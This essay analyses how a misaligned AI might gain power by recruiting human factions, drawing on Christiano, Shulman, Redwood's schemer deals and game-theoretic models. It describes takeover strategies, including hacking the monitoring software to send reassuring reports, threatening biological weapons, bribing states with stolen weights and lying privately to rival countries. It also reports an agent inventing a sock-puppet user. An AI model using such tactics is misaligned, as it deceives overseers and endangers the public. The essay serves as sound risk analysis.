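# Could a misaligned AI gain power by recruiting human factions as allies?

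## What it would mean for an AI to have human allies

On 10 November 2026, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that an AI system trying to undermine human control could act to "recruit human allies or to play off humans with conflicting goals" (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). He was giving the second of three talks in a public series that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton hosts, under the title "Staying in control of self-improving AI" (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*). Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on making advanced AI do what people intend. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

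Christiano's remark suggests that an AI could gain power with the help of particular human groups and benefit from the conflicts between them. Most accounts of AI takeover instead describe machines opposing humanity as a whole.

Christiano also described how this would look from outside. Suppose a government takes drastic action to shut an AI down. The AI can create confusion about what is going on, and "a person on the street", as he put it, cannot tell whether AI caused the trouble or whether a government or a technology company is abusing AI. A decent person who believes that officials are staging a power grab has a reason to resist the shutdown, and may protest, sue or refuse an order without any AI having asked. That belief could be reasonable, because governments and companies really could abuse AI, and a government that did so could conveniently blame a rogue AI.

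An AI takeover means AI systems gaining control over society that humans can no longer reverse. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports a similar definition that Christiano gave in the first lecture. In his version, AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and anyone who tried to stop them, including Donald Trump, would have no more success than a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the odds of this happening within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Days later, he told Patel in an interview (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%.

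Those figures are one researcher's judgment, and they cover takeover by any route. The scenario he described to Patel relies mostly on machines. In Häggström's (2026) summary of it in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, a swarm of AI agents gains control of the company that built it, copies itself to outside computers, spreads through the internet's infrastructure and then overthrows the US government. The summary does not mention recruited humans. Whether or not one accepts Christiano's odds, one could therefore consider human allies a side issue or the most plausible route to takeover.

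### Why an AI might seek power

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Here, a system has goals if it consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will bring about some favoured outcome, a definition taken from *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022). The system need not be conscious to meet this definition. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that training pushes AI systems towards more complex strategic behaviour whether or not they strategise consciously as people do.

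Modern AI models can develop unintended goals because developers reward behaviour instead of programming goals directly, and training strengthens whatever produced the rewarded behaviour. Ngo and colleagues retell two cases. In one, human raters rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball, and the system learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera so that it only looked like grasping. In the other, a program earned rewards for opening boxes in a toy world where keys were scarce. When the researchers later made keys plentiful, it kept skilfully collecting them, even though most no longer opened anything. The program had learned, roughly, the goal of collecting keys, and nobody could have told this from its behaviour in training.

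Ngo and colleagues expect larger versions of both failures. An AI whose human graders are sometimes mistaken may learn to be convincing instead of truthful. And because many real tasks involve getting resources, an AI may come to pursue resources for their own sake.

In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that some intermediate aims help with almost any final aim. An AI could therefore have a use for resources even if it didn't value them for their own sake. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's version is that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Ngo and colleagues list four such aims: acquiring money and tools, staying in existence, keeping one's goals from being changed, and getting others to do what one wants, "by manipulating them, or by forming coalitions with them". The standard argument therefore already includes the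 idea of human allies, without any extra assumption about an AI's character.

A theorem supports part of that argument. Turner and colleagues (2021) defined the power of a situation as its average value across a wide range of possible goals, and proved that the best strategies for randomly drawn goals tend to lead to high-power situations. But training does not draw goals at random, so the theorem supports a tendency and cannot predict what a given system will do. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and concluded that it did not justify extreme confidence either that power-seeking by misaligned AI is a large threat to humanity's survival or that it is no threat. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* still cites that conclusion three years later.

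A misaligned AI that understood its situation would have reason to behave well while humans could still correct it, because good behaviour leads its supervisors to trust it and deploy more copies. Ngo and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. Most of the AI's future helpers would first encounter it as a useful, polite product.

### What it would need people for

An AI depends on people to make its chips, keep its data centres running and supply its electricity. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) considers an AI that escapes control before robots are good enough to replace human labour. Such an AI could still gain more power by paying individuals or companies to carry out tasks, covertly influencing leaders and public opinion, or hacking critical infrastructure. Confinement to the internet would limit it less than one might expect, because the head of an organisation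 can already work entirely remotely and rely on other people for physical tasks.

An AI's most basic need is computing power, because it cannot run without it. Money buys both computing power and labour, though an AI might also earn or steal money. A less obvious need is legal cover. Courts generally treat an AI system as a tool, not a person, so a bank account, a lease or a laboratory permit needs a human or a company behind it. An AI could forge an identity, but a real firm with a real director passes checks that a forged identity fails.

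Human allies could also protect an AI from being shut down. Some people decide on a shutdown and others carry it out, and someone can obstruct it at either stage. An owner can contest the order in court, an engineer can delay, or a neighbouring state can refuse to switch off its own copy. Such an ally may have to do very little. Christiano's point about confusion applies here, because people who doubt that a shutdown is legitimate can obstruct it without sympathising with the AI.

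Some of the people who could meet these needs would be more valuable allies than others. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) formally models an AI that depends on humans for certain inputs, such as computing and its supply chain, and considers a small elite that controls them. In the model, this elite stays better off than it was before AI until the AI is nearly independent, even if the AI is not aligned at all. Everyone else needs the AI to be well aligned at a much earlier stage to stay better off, assuming they also have less bargaining power and more to lose in a conflict. Their position is weaker partly because an AI can replace any one of them with another. If the model is roughly right, the people whose help matters most also have the least to fear from giving it, until late in the process.

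A sceptic's analysis gives the need for people some weight as well. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, worked with an engineer and a mathematician on whether AI could cause human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* he names four things an AI would need:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
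- the ability to persuade humans to help and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to carry on with no humans left to support it

The team concluded that an AI lacking any of them would fail to cause extinction, but takeover is a lower bar. An AI that wanted control could do without the fourth item if people were willing to run the power stations. The third item is harder than it looks. Its two halves conflict because anyone who helps the AI might also expose it.

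### Knowing, unwitting and coerced allies

A faction is a human group, such as a company, a state, a political movement, or a camp inside one of these, whose interests conflict with those of other groups. Factions and individuals could help a misaligned AI knowingly, unwittingly, or under coercion. A knowing ally is aware that it is helping an AI that acts for its own ends. An unwitting ally believes it is serving a human employer, a cause, or itself as the AI's user. A coerced ally helps because of a threat. The nine cases below are fictional.

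| | Knowing | Unwitting | Coerced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | A failing cloud provider works out that its best customer is an AI with no owner, and keeps renting it servers. | A freight firm ships laboratory equipment for a client it has only ever met by email. The client is an AI. | An electricity company keeps quiet about a break-in because an AI threatens to black out its customers. |
| State | A government losing a war shelters an AI that escaped from its enemy's laboratory. | A ministry relaxes its rules on data centres after months of briefings that its AI assistant has slanted. | A small country stays out of an international shutdown after an AI threatens its banks. |
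| Movement | Activists who think machines should succeed humanity help an AI copy itself to new servers. | A protest group takes money and slogans from a tireless online organiser who does not exist. | A party leader drops a call for AI controls when an AI threatens to publish private messages. |

The distinction between unwitting, knowing and coerced allies matters mostly because different remedies work on each. Unwitting allies may stop once they are told the truth. Knowing allies are already aware of it, so stopping them depends on what the AI can offer, whether they believe it will deliver, and what legal penalties they could face. Coerced allies would often like to get out, but need someone who can protect them.

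Some people would need little persuading to knowingly ally with an AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* mentions people who would be happy to see superintelligent AI replace humanity and might deliberately give an AI the goal of preserving itself. It also mentions well-intentioned people who might do the same because they believe the AI is conscious and sympathize with it.

Deceiving people takes less than any of this, and Christiano's lectures included a real attempt. During a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude tried to get human maintainers of a software project to accept code they had good reason to refuse. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, recounts that the agent set up a second agent, which posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the request. A maintainer who accepted the code would have been an unwitting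 ally in the strict sense. The case also shows that an AI can invent some members of its coalition, and that these can help win over real ones.

### Neighbouring questions and mixed cases

People might use an obedient AI to seize power for themselves. In such an AI-enabled coup, the danger comes from the people the AI obeys. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) contrasts this with the danger of misaligned AI and describes a tension between the two. Alignment is the usual remedy for a misaligned AI, but a fully aligned AI pursues human goals, and the humans who controlled it would hold an unparalleled concentration of power. The essay adds that plausibly nobody can be trusted with that much power.

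AI systems might also collude with each other. Ngo and colleagues worry that if developers rely on one copy of a model to supervise another, the two copies could cooperate without anyone noticing. Such collusion needs no human help, but it could make human help easier to get, as the example of the agent with its made-up user suggests.

A coup and a takeover with allies are defined differently but may be impossible to tell apart in practice. A faction might use an AI to plan its rise to office and believe it controls the AI, while each step that strengthens the faction also gives the AI more decisions to make. Ngo and colleagues describe something similar, in which AI assistants feed their users biased information and take on more and more tasks until they effectively control large corporations. Under the definitions above, the faction is an unwitting ally if the AI is misaligned and a would-be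 tyrant using a capable tool if it is not. Both kinds of AI obey until the faction orders something that would reduce the AI's power. Before that, the faction can't tell which kind it has any better than Christiano's person on the street could.

People and institutions can extend AI's influence for their own reasons, without any plot. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) gives the examples of companies that resist AI regulation for the sake of future profits, states that compete in AI research, and people who try to reduce the stigma on intimate relationships with AI agents. Calling them all allies would make the term cover most of the economy, so it is better kept for cases where a misaligned AI seeks out, steers or exploits the help. But such an AI would need to do much less recruiting if people were already acting in ways that helped it, and an outside observer would struggle to tell whether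 an AI had influenced a company or the company was only pursuing profit.

Nobody has yet documented a misaligned AI taking power through a human coalition, so all the evidence is indirect, and each kind bears on a different part of the question. Bargaining arguments can establish whether an AI and a faction would both have reason to deal, given what each wants. Formal models turn such assumptions into exact conditions but leave out most of politics. The history of conquest offers real cases of small outside forces that took over large societies with local help, but the outsiders were human, and failed attempts left fewer records. Espionage files show how individuals come to betray an organisation, though they come mostly from spies who got caught. A written scenario or a tabletop exercise can expose a missing step in a story but can't show how likely the story is. Experiments measure single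 skills, such as persuasion, under conditions the experimenter chose. Incidents with deployed systems happen in real use, but they involve AI weaker than the kind that could take over. What developers and governments monitor today bears on whether anyone would notice in time.

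## The argument that an AI could bargain with rival groups

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has followed AI risk since the 2000s, has argued that a misaligned AI could give powerful people several reasons to help it. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023), Dwarkesh Patel asked him how hostile AI systems could take over from humanity. Shulman's answer covered hacking, biological weapons, robots and human politics. On politics, he assumed only that an AI would do at least as well as effective human politicians.

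### What the AI would offer

Shulman starts from a scenario in which people have lost control of the AI without noticing. Developers use software to monitor, restrict and retrain an AI. An AI that hacks the computers running this software can send back reassuring reports while it ignores the restrictions. Its best plan might then be to wait, which would not require bargaining with anyone. If rival countries race to build automated factories and armies, the AI can help them until the armies stop taking orders.

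An AI has to bargain if it acts early, perhaps because it fears discovery or because a newer model is about to replace it. At that stage it depends on large data centres that governments can find and destroy. Shulman notes that an AI could steal money online, as North Korea does to fund itself, and use it to hire people, but tens of billions of dollars would not pay for a nation-sized military. The AI would need a state, or something close to one, to provide land, factories and protection.

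A misaligned AI could offer rival groups its own abilities. If it controls its servers, it can copy out its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and Shulman thinks the knowledge in them might be worth as much as the planet. Countries behind in AI would have the most to gain. If the United States and its allies were ahead, the AI could offer North Korea, Russia or China the technology to catch up. In exchange, it would ask for workers and for sites where it could build robots and server farms under its own control. These countries would have little reason to trust the AI, so it would hand over some goods whose benefits they could check at once.

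An AI could also make threats. Shulman focused on biological weapons because they need far less heavy equipment than nuclear ones. An AI able to kill most of humanity could deter a government from bombing its data centres, much as one superpower deters another. It could offer a cure only to those who surrendered, and threaten individual leaders whose movements it had tracked by hacking. Patel doubted that a government would give in, since it ought to see that the AI wanted a complete takeover and prefer terrible losses to that. Shulman answered that the government would be choosing between certain death now and a promise the AI might keep.

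A government would also have to think about its rivals. If it turned the AI down, another country might accept, or the leading powers might pull further ahead. Fear of either outcome could push a government to accept a deal even if it would prefer that nobody made one.

Shulman concludes that human factions, each pursuing its own interests, could plausibly do much of the work of subjugating humanity. He draws partly on the Spanish conquest of Mexico, in which most of the fighters who overthrew the Aztecs were local. He also thinks an AI might need only a few allies if it could make them strong enough. In the Iraq wars, as he recalls, better-aimed weapons let US forces inflict roughly a hundred times the losses they took. An AI could give an ally a similar advantage and help it find the hidden submarines and truck-mounted missiles that other countries rely on for nuclear deterrence. The ally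 might soon be too dangerous to attack, and the AI could keep building up industry in the ally's territory.

Shulman was skeptical of Patel's suggestion that a superhuman chatbot could destroy a country's morale with propaganda. He said that people resist persuasion and that it is not a "magic weapon". He expects it to matter as one tool among several, and perhaps to tip a close contest.

### Weak points in the offer

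How much the AI's technology is worth to a group depends on what that group could get without it. A country whose own AI is six months behind would in effect gain six months of progress from a deal. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, thinks a gap of this size could be decisive while AI is rapidly improving, and fears that defenders that far behind a hostile AI would lose. Tom Davidson, who has modelled AI's effects on economic growth, replied that six months seemed tolerable because factories and other physical infrastructure take years to build. If Davidson is right, a lagging country would lose less by refusing the deal.

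The buyer can check that a missile hits its target, but it will struggle to check what else the missile's software can do. Shulman himself describes AI systems that design robots to be vulnerable from the start. Patel compares this to Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture, which showed how a creator of the Unix operating system could keep a secret login to it. A cautious government could therefore accept stolen documents or a drug formula more safely than anything that runs the AI's code. Documents and formulas are useful, but they would not let a weak country catch up with a strong one.

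A government that shelters an AI also has some power over it, because it can cut the AI's electricity, at least until the AI controls its own supply. The government might take the AI's technology and then shut the AI down. If the AI later gains the advantage, it might discard the government. Each side can foresee being cheated, and this commitment problem could stop the deal.

Threats could also undermine the AI's offer. Shulman treats threats and rewards as working together, but an AI that threatened everyone with a plague would give rival states a strong reason to unite. A private threat to one leader would divide them better, if that leader kept it secret.

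The fear that a rival will accept first is probably the strongest part of the argument, but it depends on what governments believe about each other. Later in the same interview, Shulman said solid evidence that an AI was planning a takeover would help governments cooperate, because each would be more motivated to stop the AI and could expect the others to be too. An escaped AI that openly asks for a country of its own to build in would give them much of that evidence. The AI would have a better chance of making a deal if governments were still arguing about whether any AI was misaligned, or if its partner did not know who was making the offer.

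### Would any government agree?

Patel wondered what government would be "stupid enough" to help an AI build robot armies. He hoped that even China or Russia would refuse. He found it easier to imagine an AI posing as the Yakuza, Japan's organised crime groups, and asking for a server farm because Amazon wouldn't rent it one.

Shulman agreed that one might hope so, but said the AI would have plenty of arguments. It could say that it had never elected the officials it was supposed to obey. It could say that it had no wish to harm people and that treating its partners well would take very little of its resources, which might even be true. And it could repeat that somebody else would take the deal. It could use stolen information about the people it was bargaining with to tailor these arguments to each of them.

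Patel then gave an example that weakened his own objection. For decades Lyndon Johnson convinced conservative Southern politicians that he was on their side. They promoted and funded him, and as president he became, in Patel's view, the biggest force for American liberalism since Franklin Roosevelt. The example shows that shrewd people can misjudge an ally for that long. But Johnson's backers thought they were helping an ordinary politician, while a government approached by an escaped AI would know it was dealing with something less familiar. Johnson's career is therefore better evidence that an AI could win allies who don't know they are helping an AI than that it could win allies who do.

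Patel's objection also works better for a stable government than for other factions. A ruler who is losing a civil war, or a company a month from bankruptcy, may have little left to lose. They would get the benefits of a deal, while everyone would bear the risk of a takeover. Within a government, a general or a minister might also accept a deal that the cabinet would have rejected, and then tell colleagues that the country's own engineers had developed what the AI provided.

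### Plotting while in training

Shulman's most reassuring point is that training could expose a plotting AI before it escapes. Training strengthens whatever earns high ratings, so the AI must keep producing what its evaluators like best, including, in his example, good plans for suppressing a robot rebellion. If evaluators reward evidence of a plot, training pushes the AI towards any small change that would make it reveal that evidence. Shulman says no human coup or conspiracy has ever faced anything so difficult.

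Patel asked about communist spies on the Manhattan Project, who did their physics well while passing on secrets. Shulman thought the comparison failed because sabotage was not the spies' job and nobody rewired a spy's brain a little each time the spy helped the project. This difficulty is one reason he put the chance of a forcible takeover at only one in four or one in five.

Testing by developers would make recruiting people especially risky for a misaligned AI. Developers can stage tempting situations to see what an AI does, so an AI talking to a sympathetic foreign official has to consider that the conversation may be a test. If it makes an offer during a test, its developers learn what it wants and can retrain it. This danger mostly disappears once the AI has secretly taken over the monitoring, which is why Shulman can believe both that the plot is extraordinarily hard and that the bargaining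 would be easy. Deployed systems fall between these two situations, because they talk to real outsiders all day but their developers can still correct them.

### Why not ally with other AIs?

An AI looking for partners might prefer other AIs to people. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote with colleagues, misaligned AIs end up controlling the world and killing everyone. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, accepted much of the scenario for the sake of argument but thought that defences run by many independent groups might stop the AIs' final attack. Lukas Finnveden, who has written about making deals with AIs, countered in the discussion under Buterin's reply that AIs with entirely separate origins could still all turn out misaligned, and could then overthrow humanity together and "divide the spoils".

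Davidson asked why AIs planning a coup would collude with each other "rather than with some human group". A single AI that sides with people can inform on all the others, and people can openly offer it a reward backed by courts and contracts. The AIs have no such backing for their promises to each other, and each can see that the others are willing to lie and break the law. Davidson compared them to revolutionaries who turn on each other after destroying the rule of law.

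Another commenter, GideonF, gave a numerical example of the incentive to defect. If three misaligned AIs could win together and each take a third of the future, one of them might do better by helping humanity defeat the other two in return for, say, 80%.

Thane Ruthenis replied that no such deal could be genuine, because ordinary humans could neither force a superintelligence to keep it nor verify that the AI meant to. If they asked for a tool to check its intentions, the AI would give them one that didn't work, with the flaw hidden where they would never find it. It would betray them as soon as they stopped being useful.

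Finnveden's doubts were more practical. He expected the AIs to find some way to communicate with each other. He also thought people were unlikely to offer AIs a large share of all future resources, and that once AIs were capable enough, people could no longer judge which one was telling the truth about the others. And AIs might not need to trust each other's promises if they could arrange for each to keep some bargaining power after the takeover. Davidson conceded that superintelligent AIs would eventually be competent enough to find useful deals, while humans might not. But he pointed out that a few people could make an offer without the agreement of all humanity. Finnveden answered that a few people would struggle to give an AI legal rights that nobody would later revoke, though an AI with modest goals might settle for a large amount of bitcoin.

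Davidson was thinking of human groups that want to prevent a takeover, but most of his reasons apply equally to a group that wants power for itself. A military junta can also negotiate openly and protect a data centre, and it needs nobody else's agreement. Ruthenis's objection is weaker against this kind of alliance than it first seems. A faction that can't verify the AI's intentions will probably lose in the end, but it may wrongly believe it can verify them and sign anyway. The AI would then get its servers even if the faction later loses.

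Several AIs could also agree to act together and still hire people for whatever they couldn't yet do with robots. The main disagreement is over how long human partners would stay worth having. Davidson's case is most convincing if AIs are only somewhat better than people at strategy, and Ruthenis's if they are far better.

### Could people make a better offer?

If a faction can tempt an AI with an offer, the rest of society could try to win it back with another. In early 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described what such an offer would have to beat. In his account, an AI compares its best option for seizing power with its best option for staying within the rules. The appeal of seizing power depends on the chance of success, how much the AI wants the power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, and how bad failure would be. Carlsmith's example is an employee who considers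 hacking her company's payment system for $10 million. She thinks her chances are about even, she would have to live on the run, and she dislikes lying and stealing. Her decision therefore depends as much on how happy she is in her job as on how good the company's security is.

In a simplified calculation, the share of resources people must offer an AI for its cooperation can rise quickly. Suppose the AI values resources in strict proportion to their amount, loses nothing if a takeover fails, and gets nothing if people break their promise to share. Let *p* be its chance of taking over and *q* its confidence that people will keep their promise. Cooperating is as good for the AI as attempting a takeover when people offer it a share *p*/*q* of all future resources.

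| Chance of taking over | AI fully trusts the promise | AI gives it even odds | AI gives it one chance in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| 10% | 10% | 20% | everything |
| 50% | 50% | everything | no offer is enough |

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) proposes deals with AIs at or below the top row. Redwood is a non-profit that works on AI safety, and a schemer is an AI that hides its misalignment while working against its overseers. In Redwood's fictional example, a company in March 2028 uses a schemer that is too weak to take over. The schemer sabotages some safety research, and its developers never find out. In December the company deploys a stronger model, which eventually takes over. If the developers had made a deal with the earlier AI, it might have warned them.

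Under the deal, the company would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests, since the AI can't sign a contract itself. In return the AI would reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging research and report any security holes it knew about. Most of the money would stay invested until better tools could show whether the AI had kept its word.

Redwood Research argues that people have an advantage over any future AI that might reward the schemer for its help, because people already exist and can negotiate now. The schemer's successors can't promise it anything yet, and they may not share its goals. Redwood compares the schemer to someone in a besieged city who considers opening the gates in the hope that the attackers will be grateful. Such traitors have had mixed luck. A city may have too many potential traitors to pay them all, whereas developers might need to win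 over only one AI or a few.

A human faction could weaken that advantage, because it also exists already. It can approach the same AI, make its own promises, and raise the AI's chance of success. Take an AI in the top row that thinks people are 50% likely to keep their promises, so that a promise of 2% of the future would satisfy it. Suppose a faction's help would raise its chance of takeover to 10%, and the faction wanted half of what they gained. The AI would then expect 5% of the future from rebelling, so everyone else would have to promise it 10%. Carlsmith, in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, warns of a similar "bidding war" in which the rival bidder is a coalition of AIs. He adds that if an AI wanted a large fraction of the world's resources, meeting its demand might not be worthwhile, and a promise to do so would be harder to believe.

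An AI with limited wants would settle for much less. Redwood gives the examples of an AI that cares about its own well-being in some easily satisfied sense, or about a cause such as animal welfare. Once such an AI has what it wants, it gains little from owning the whole world. A faction could satisfy it, but society could probably match the faction's offer and add a safer life. An AI that wanted something society refused to grant, such as freedom from all oversight, would still have a reason to go to the faction.

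A deal also requires the AI to trust the offer. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that it could, because an AI that is good at telling real situations from fake ones should recognise a real offer. But people have already made false offers to AIs in experiments, so he suggests a special channel in which developers would never lie. Redwood makes a similar suggestion and adds that companies should pay promptly in small early deals to build a track record. Both are more hopeful about weaker AIs than about superintelligent ones, which could often take whatever anyone offered them.

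One reader, commenting on *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, expected even AIs that were unsure of winning to place almost no value on peaceful alternatives. The reader saw little overlap between AI and human values, and doubted that people could commit themselves to sharing the future. The lack of overlap isn't a serious obstacle by itself, since people with very different aims trade all the time. The doubt about commitment is harder to answer, because governments change and a later one could break the agreement.

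In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Matthew Barnett goes beyond individual deals and proposes giving AIs legal freedoms, so that they could pursue their goals openly and would have less reason to deceive people or escape. Factions could then have much less to offer them. But these freedoms would not stop an AI that wanted control for its own sake from seeking it, and they could make recruitment easier, because an AI that can own property and sign contracts does not need a front company to hire people. Redwood's foundation carries a smaller version of the same risk, which is why its trustees would have to refuse anything illegal or dangerous.

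If every offer failed, people might still have to share power with an AI that they couldn't remove. It might have more backup copies than anyone could destroy without shutting down the internet, or weapons that would make a fight too destructive. Governments could try to confine it to one territory or industry. Any such truce would be fragile, because an AI with long-term goals would still have reasons to seek more power. A truce would be more likely if a faction had taken the AI in, since attacking the AI would then mean attacking a country with people in it.

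## Formal models of divide and rule

The case for bargaining leaves open how much trust, and how much fear of a rival, a faction would need to side with an AI. To work this out, a modeller lists the players, their possible moves and how much each player values each outcome, then looks for stable outcomes, in which no player would gain by changing only its own choice.

### A game with two factions

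Take an invented case in which an AI approaches two rival countries. Each must join the AI or refuse, without knowing what the other will do. The AI's chance of taking over is 10% if neither joins, 50% if one does and 90% if both do. If the AI loses, a country that refused gets 10 and a country that joined gets nothing. If the AI wins, a country that refused gets nothing, and a country that joined gets 12 provided the AI keeps its word. Let *q* be the chance that it does. Each country can then expect, on average:

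| | Rival refuses | Rival joins |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 9 | 5 |
| Join | 6*q* | 10.8*q* |

If the rival refuses, a country does better by refusing too, because 6*q* can never reach 9. Joint refusal is therefore always stable. If the rival joins, joining is better once 10.8*q* exceeds 5, which happens when *q* is above about 0.46. Both countries joining is then stable as well, and each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

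In the game known as a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, but a hunter who doubts the other will stay at his post does better to chase a hare alone. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a similar game between an AI and the human authorities, with one stable outcome in which both attack and another in which neither does. The model treats the authorities as a single player, so the AI cannot divide them.

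Suppose there are two countries, and one thinks its rival will join with probability *r*. It expects a payoff of 6*q* + 4.8*qr* from joining and 9 − 4*r* from refusing, so fear of its rival leads it to join when *r* is greater than (9 − 6*q*)/(4 + 4.8*q*).

| Chance that the AI keeps its word | What each gets if both join | A country joins if it puts its rival's chance of joining above |
|---|---|---|
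| 0.4 | 4.3 | no chance is high enough |
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 94% |
| 0.6 | 6.5 | 78% |
| 0.8 | 8.6 | 54% |
| 1 | 10.8 | 34% |

In the middle rows, the countries can get trapped on the AI's side. At *q* = 0.6, each gets 6.5 if both join and 9 if both refuse, but neither can gain by leaving on its own. The trap disappears when *q* passes about 0.83, because each country then does better if both join than if both refuse, though everyone else may still lose.

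The AI can therefore make its promises more believable or make each country more afraid of the other, but neither is enough alone. If *q* is below 0.46, even a country certain that its rival will join does better to refuse. And a country that puts its rival's chance of joining below 34% will refuse even an AI that it trusts completely. To get around this second limit, the AI would have to raise its offer from 12 to more than 18. A country that trusted it completely would then do better to accept, regardless of what its rival did.

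The AI could create fear by lying. At *q* = 0.6, it could tell each country in private that the other had already joined, and if both believed it, both would join. The lie would be much harder to sustain if the countries decided in turn and in public. The second country would copy the first, so the first would refuse, because refusing would give both countries 9 and joining would give both 6.5. Secrecy therefore helps the AI even if both countries know what it is.

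### Why threatened groups stay divided

The two countries in this game can refuse, but they can't pool their strength. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) models when groups would make sacrifices to pool theirs. One side wants to limit AI to uses that help workers instead of replacing them. The other side, which wants no such limits, is a human movement rather than a misaligned AI, but the mathematics would apply to other kinds of opponent.

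The worker movement and its opponent fight a series of battles over a line of territories, and each battle moves the front by one place. The movement has *m* parts and the opponent has *n*. The opponent is *s* times as strong in total, and each side divides its strength equally among its parts. One part from each side fights in each battle, and each part's chance of winning is proportional to its strength. The movement loses the war once its defeats outnumber its victories by *m*, and wins once its victories outnumber its defeats by *n*. Its chance of winning the war is (1 − *x*ᵐ)/(1 − *x*ᵐ⁺ⁿ), where *x* = *sm*/*n*. If *x* = 1, the chance is *m*/(*m* + *n*).

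Suppose a worker movement faces an opponent that is four times as strong but has ten parts. The formula gives the movement a 60% chance of winning if it is united, 39% if it splits in two, and about 8% if it splits in three. The whole movement is stronger than each of the opponent's parts, but a third of it is weaker. Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is best against any sufficiently strong opponent. Against a weak one, splitting can help slightly, because a movement with more parts can survive more defeats.

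A single AI, or many copies that share its goals, would be closer to a united movement than to one split into ten parts. The formula gives a united movement a 20% chance of winning against a united opponent four times as strong, and a movement split into two halves a 12% chance. Unity improves the weaker side's chances but doesn't make up for the difference in strength.

The groups then vote on whether to unite, and any of them can veto it. Uniting has an immediate cost *c* for each group and brings it a benefit *b* in every later period if the movement wins. Groups discount future benefits at a rate *r*. A group votes to unite if (*b*/*c*) × Δ*p* / (eʳ − 1) ≥ 1, where Δ*p* is how much uniting raises the chance of winning. In the example with ten opposing parts, uniting two halves raises that chance by 21 percentage points. If *r* is 0.1, a group agrees if the benefit in each period is at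 least half of the initial cost. If *r* is 1, the benefit has to be about eight times the cost.

Impatience is thus one reason for a veto, and Park and Tegmark derive four others:

- Naive members underestimate the harm they would suffer from losing.
- Collaborationists expect to gain from the other side's victory.
- Defeatists think the opponent is so strong that unity would be useless.
- Complacent members think it is so weak that unity is unnecessary.

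An AI trying to prevent an alliance could exploit the last two by telling one faction that AI is harmless and another that resistance is hopeless. If each believed what it was told, neither would join.

Park and Tegmark support the model with historical cases. One is Keep America Beautiful, an anti-litter charity that packaging companies created. They argue that the charity divided environmentalists who wanted to clean up litter from those who wanted less packaging. They call this evidence preliminary, and it tests the model only weakly because they chose cases that illustrate it. The model's veto is also unrealistic, since most alliances can form without a member who holds out. Without the veto, one collaborationist would do much less damage.

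*Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier, 2004) models how a kleptocrat, a ruler who uses office to take the country's wealth, can stay in power by dividing the opposition. The ruler taxes two groups of producers. Either group can propose to remove the ruler but needs the other's agreement. If one group does so, the ruler can tax it more heavily and offer the proceeds to the other in return for its loyalty. Each group can foresee this, so neither proposes anything, and the ruler goes on exploiting both. This strategy works best when foreign aid or natural resources give the ruler money for bribes, and when the groups care little about the future.

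The ruler never pays the bribe, because the threat of paying it is enough to prevent a challenge. If an AI used the same strategy, investigators looking for payments to its allies might find none. But the ruler starts out with the power to tax, which an AI hiding on rented servers lacks. The model fits better once an AI controls something both factions depend on, such as their electricity or banking.

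### The commitment problem

The trust lever depends on whether a promise will still hold after the AI gains power. Political scientists have studied this problem between states, and in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, applies their bargaining theory of war to AI. He assumes that an AI and humanity have conflicting goals and roughly comparable power. In his model, they can fight over a stock of resources or agree on how to share it.

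Fighting destroys some of the resources, so there is always a division that both sides should prefer to war. If each side has a 50% chance of winning and a war would destroy 20% of the total, each can expect 40% from fighting. Any agreement that gives each side more than 40% is better for both.

One reason they might fight anyway is that they disagree about who would win. If each puts its own chance of winning at 70%, each demands at least 56%, and no division can satisfy both. Goldstein expects such disagreements to be common, because AI abilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought such a war before. People who think of AI as a docile tool may also assume they can't lose.

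The other main reason is a commitment problem. The sides may agree about the odds, and there may be a deal that both prefer to war, but one side can't trust the other to keep it because the other will later be strong enough to break it.

Suppose a country shelters an AI for two years, and the two share the same amount of resources each year. A war in either year would permanently destroy a fifth of the resources, and the winner would keep the rest from then on. The AI's chance of winning is 10% in the first year and 90% in the second. If the country attacks at once, it can expect 72% of each year's resources, or 1.44 years' worth. If it waits, the AI can demand at least 72% of the second year's resources, because that is what it could expect from a war that year. This would leave the country with at most 28%. Even if the AI gave it everything in the first year, the country would get only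 1.28 years' worth by waiting, so it attacks.

The AI and the country would both do better if the AI left the country three quarters of the resources in each year. The country would get 1.5 years' worth, and the AI would get 0.5 instead of the 0.16 it could expect from a war in the first year. But the AI would have no reason to accept only a quarter in the second year.

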